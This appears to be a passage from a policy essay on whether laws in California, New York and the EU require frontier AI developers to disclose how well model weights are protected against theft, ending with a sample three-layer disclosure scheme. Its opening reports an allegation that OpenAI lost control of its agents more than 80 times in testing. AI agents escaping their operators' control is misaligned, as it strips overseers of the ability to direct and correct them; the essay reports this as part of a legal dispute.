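OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and says it will keep working with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

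Bonta's complaint also describes his difficulty getting information from OpenAI. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. To prove that a description of weight security was false, he would probably need the same kind of internal records, such as access logs and test results.

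## Could a law ask for a security level without helping attackers?

A state could require each large developer to publish the security level of its weights, for example that its defenses can probably stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Thieves would read this too. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers describe their security publicly only "at a general level" and give a government agency detailed documentation on request.

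### The case for general descriptions

Details about a defence save an attacker work. An attacker who learns which product holds a developer's encryption keys can buy the same product and look for flaws in it unobserved. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to explore the developer's own systems, and each attempt could be detected. Few people dispute this, and even laws that demand disclosure allow redactions.

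A level reveals no such details, but publishing it could still help a thief choose a target, and most criminals look for easy ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang has the resources to attack one of two developers. It has a 60 percent chance of stealing the weights from the first, which is at SL2, and a 10 percent chance with the second, which is at SL3. If the gang can't tell them apart and picks at random, its chance of success is 35 percent. If both developers publish their levels, the gang picks the first, and its chance rises to 60 percent.

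A published security level can also mislead readers. Attackers improve, so a level that was accurate in January may be wrong by December, and readers who rely on it may be worse off than readers who know they have been told little. Once customers compare levels, companies also have a reason to buy the cheapest measures that earn a given level, even if spending the money elsewhere would improve security more.

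### How strong are the replies?

Stating a security level doesn't have to reveal the controls behind it. Manufacturers sell safes with ratings for how long they resist an expert with power tools, and a burglar can't learn from the rating where to drill. Similarly, in its May 2025 list of attackers, Anthropic said that it did not claim to stop states that targeted it, but not how they could get in. No theft is publicly known to have followed, which is weak evidence that the list did no harm, since a successful theft might stay hidden.

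A state intelligence service as capable as the SolarWinds attackers can also learn how good a developer's defences are without reading its website. In the example above, publication doesn't raise the 60 percent chance of success for an attacker who can already probe both developers. The danger comes from attackers who could steal from the weaker developer but couldn't tell which one it was without publication.

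Even against them, publication could help if it pushes the weaker developer to improve. If that developer reaches SL3 before the gang strikes, the gang's chance of success falls to 10 percent. With these figures, publishing the levels makes theft less likely overall if the weaker developer has a better than even chance of improving in time. It is a matter of judgement whether real developers would react that quickly. The claim that a published low level invites attack is also a judgement, because the one or two known thefts of frontier weights are too few to compare developers that published a level with developers that didn't.

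Supporters of disclosure also argue that customers and governments can't account for a risk they don't know about. If a bank can't tell which of two AI suppliers is better protected, it can't choose to pay more for that one, and an insurer can't charge the other a higher premium. But a large customer can ask for audit reports in confidence, and a government can demand a private filing. The argument for publication is stronger for people who could be harmed by a stolen model but have no contract with the developer.

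Publication also lets people with inside knowledge contradict the developer. An engineer who knows that 300 colleagues can copy the weights would notice a false public claim about insider access and could report it. This works only if the claim is specific, because a phrase like "layered controls" is too vague to contradict.

The objection about ageing is supported by RAND's own expectation that some attacks will change very rapidly, but it applies more to fixed lists of measures than to levels defined in terms of attackers. The objection about labels is a plausible prediction about how managers would behave, but a description without a level doesn't prevent the problem, because a company can also collect certificates to mention in its description.

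### What two earlier bills required

SB 53 is a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid industry opposition, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models as well as describe how they did so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training began, to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that were "appropriate in light of the risks", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. That definition fits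 RAND's two classes of state operation, OC4 and OC5, and perhaps the best criminal groups.

This wording would have settled several questions that SB 53 leaves open. The bill called for "physical" protections, which include guards at a data centre. It also covered unauthorised access and misuse, so it would have applied to an intruder who ran the model on the developer's own machines without copying it. It covered every copy under the developer's control, whether or not the model had been launched.

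*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, called the reference to sophisticated attackers the bill's "single biggest flaw". It quoted a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which could be read as requiring protections good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reliably stop the most capable of these services. With "reasonable" in the text, a developer whose weights were stolen by such a service could argue that it had done all anyone could fairly expect.

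The word "reasonable" also makes the duty vague. SB 1047 listed factors for courts to consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. If the whole industry had weak security, a developer with weak security would have looked comparable.

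New York's original RAISE Act took a middle course. An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required a developer to implement a written protocol describing "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that, if successfully implemented, would reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". DLA Piper (2025) summarises the version Hochul signed in nearly the same terms. The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, so it would have covered small but capable models that SB 53 probably misses.

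The amended act drops the standard but still requires developers to describe their safeguards. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of DLA Piper called duties to implement safeguards "fundamentally different" from duties to describe risks. He also doubted that New York's words "in detail" would change what developers write. Another lawyer, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, expected frameworks to be more heavily redacted than the transparency reports written for the public.

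Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act required a developer to publish which attackers it could stop. Both did require the developer's protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This less noticed provision might have helped readers more than the language about sophisticated actors. A promise that at most 20 people can copy the weights would meet the requirement, but a promise to keep access "tightly managed" probably would not. The developer could have redacted the number from the public copy, but the attorney general could have asked to see it.

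Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to bring such standards back. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments and doesn't require them to be any good. It proposes third-party checks, along with an agency that can update what frameworks must contain and set minimum standards based on the best practices in companies' own commitments. The updates would answer the objection that security levels become outdated. But minimum standards could worsen the problem of labels if the agency wrote them as a list of products to buy.

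### The European security goal

The EU already requires some developers to name the attackers they defend against, though not in public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, requires signatories to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their measures "are intended to protect against". The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

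The code doesn't expressly mention nation-states as attackers. A developer of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from them, but the code sets no minimum security goal. It also refers to what security measures are intended to do, so a signatory could choose an ambitious goal and fall short. The same commitment requires enough security to keep the risk from theft acceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable.

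The code's list of measures is more specific than anything in the state laws. For unreleased weights, a signatory must:

- keep a secure register of every device and location where weights are stored;
- set up alerts in case anybody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated chip;
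- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't retain them;
- use confidential computing "as appropriate";
- admit only the staff it needs to data centres, and inspect the sites regularly.

The list also requires background checks, limits on how many people have unrestricted access, a review of everyone's authorisation at least every six months, and tests of staff integrity. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable. SB 53 leaves the meaning of "unreleased" unclear, but the code requires protection until the weights are available for download or securely deleted. A model weaker than at least one open-weight model is exempt.

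The developer explains all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In a report on each model, the developer must state the security goal, list every security measure, and explain how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, and outline the new measures it plans. It may redact only what national security laws require. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

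The public gets much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary gives "high-level descriptions" of the signatory's security measures and may leave out anything that would weaken those measures. OpenAI's public summary mentions no attackers except insiders, and xAI promises to maintain a security goal but doesn't publish it. If both companies follow the code, European officials should know which attackers each company aims to stop, but readers in California and New York don't.

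The European system also has a gap, because the report is due by the time a model goes on the market. A company that keeps its best model for internal research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, might not have to send one. The code is also voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information or recall a model was due to begin only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses the reports.

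### Who could check a level?

The existing and proposed checks differ in how much of a developer's weight security somebody outside the company would see:

| Who checks | What they would see of weight security | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditors, yearly from 2028 | The unredacted framework and the evidence needed for the audit | No additional description of weight security from the developer |
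| California's auditor registry (AB 1405) | Nothing, since a registry only lists auditors | Who the registered auditors are |
| New York's new office | The published framework, and more if it makes a rule requiring it | Depends on the rule |
| EU AI Office | The security goal, all measures and available outside reviews | A summary, if one is necessary |
| Government agency, as proposed by Anthropic | Detailed documents on request, and the types of weakness that attack tests find | A general description |
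| Independent evaluator, as proposed by Anthropic | The unredacted risk report, and answers to questions about safeguards | A published review |

Illinois has the strongest check among the three states, but an auditor needs something to measure against. If a company promises only "layered controls" in its framework, the auditor can confirm only that it has several controls. The audit would be far more useful if the company named an attacker in the framework, because the auditor could then ask for evidence that this attacker would fail.

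California's registry could help a developer or a state find an auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one. SB 1047 did require yearly audits, with a redacted report for the public and the full version for the attorney general on request.

New York's office is a natural place for a confidential filing because its parent department already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and other financial firms, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* points out. Michael Borgia, a partner at the firm, called the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country" in Cybersecurity Law Report. But the office is small and new, and checking defences against nation-state attackers takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

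Confidential files can leak, and an agency that collected detailed files from every large developer would be an excellent target for spies, who could learn about all the developers' defences in one break-in. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices and keeping only their conclusions. Anthropic's proposal to hand over documents on request would also reduce it somewhat, since the agency would not always hold every document.

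Anthropic also warns that companies may shop around for the least demanding evaluator, a problem that applies to security audits. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random. Under its proposal, evaluators would also publish an opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, which no outsider can currently judge.

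Two other parts of Anthropic's proposal go further than the state laws. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. Readers of a public risk report should also be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as somebody with all the developer's information. Theft affects several of the risks in that report, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Readers probably couldn't reach a similar conclusion from a general description of the developer's security that doesn't say which thieves it would stop.

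### A disclosure in three layers

A law could divide the information between the public, an agency and an auditor. Suppose an imaginary developer has reached SL3. Its public statement would identify the asset, the attacker and the date:

> On 1 March 2028, the frontier model weights we have not published for download were protected against theft by an outside group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million and six months, and by any one person with authorised access, whoever employs that person. This applies to every copy, including those held by partners. We expect such attempts to fail. We do not claim to stop a national intelligence service that targets us.

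The words "whoever employs that person" would have prevented much of the argument over whether Anthropic's "insiders" included the staff of cloud companies.

The confidential file would contain the evidence for the statement, and the agency could inspect it on request:

- the register of copies, with the location and protection of each;
- the number of people who can use, read or copy the weights;
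- the size of the weights and the limits on outgoing data;
- the full results of attack tests, including the testers' time, budget and starting access;
- all exceptions to the controls, and who approved them;
- the plan and dates for reaching the next level.

The auditor's public finding could be just as short as the developer's statement:

> We compared the developer's register with its systems and visited every site. An outside team with the stated resources spent six months trying to copy the weights, and a second team tried with an employee's access. Neither succeeded. In our opinion the statement was fair on 1 March 2028. It should not be relied on after 1 March 2029.

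A thief would learn very little about the defences from the two public texts, which don't mention any product, site, number of staff or limit on traffic. The thief would learn that the developer makes no claim about stopping intelligence services, but RAND has already published its doubts that any company can stop the most capable ones without government help.

The sample does worse against the objection that a low level invites attack. A developer at SL2 would have to publish that it can stop one professional with $10,000, and a gang with $1 million would conclude that it could probably get in. The law could let such a developer file its level confidentially and publish it a year later. RAND thought in 2024 that leading developers could carry out most of its priorities, several of which belong to SL3, in about a year. The delay would therefore give a serious developer a fair chance to improve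 before the gang could read its level, and the agency would know about the weakness from the start. Publication would still expose a developer that hadn't improved by then, and legislators would have to decide whether pressing all developers to improve is worth that danger.

The expiry date and the description of the attacker each address part of the ageing problem. The testers should get whatever AI agents a real gang could use. But a developer's protection can change within a year. OpenAI tightened its controls less than three months after publishing its framework, so the law should also require a new statement when protection changes enough to make the old one untrue.

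Companies would still aim for the label, but they would have to withstand a test attack to earn this one. A developer could try to arrange an easy test, so the auditor should choose the testers, and assigning auditors at random would help. At SL4 and SL5, where realistic tests are harder or impossible, the auditor should state in the public finding how much they relied on the system's design instead.

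The statement would be easier to prove false than a general description, but the auditor's approval would give the developer strong grounds for relying on SB 53's good-faith exception. A greater danger is that a cautious developer would claim less security than it could achieve, though the confidential file would show the difference.

The test itself would be a small expense for any developer the law covers. RAND's budget for an outside attack of this kind is at most $1 million, although the audit and the second team would add to that. The greater burden would come if the testers succeeded, because the developer would then have to restrict its researchers' access to the weights and perhaps rebuild some of its systems. Under the present laws, a developer can avoid making these changes by publishing a description of its security that doesn't reveal the need for them.

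A state that adopted such a rule might also have to defend it in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to consider arguing that New York's disclosure duties are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Requiring a company to judge its own defences might be more vulnerable to that argument than requiring it to list its practices. A legislature worried about this could keep the developer's claim in the confidential file and publish only the auditor's finding.
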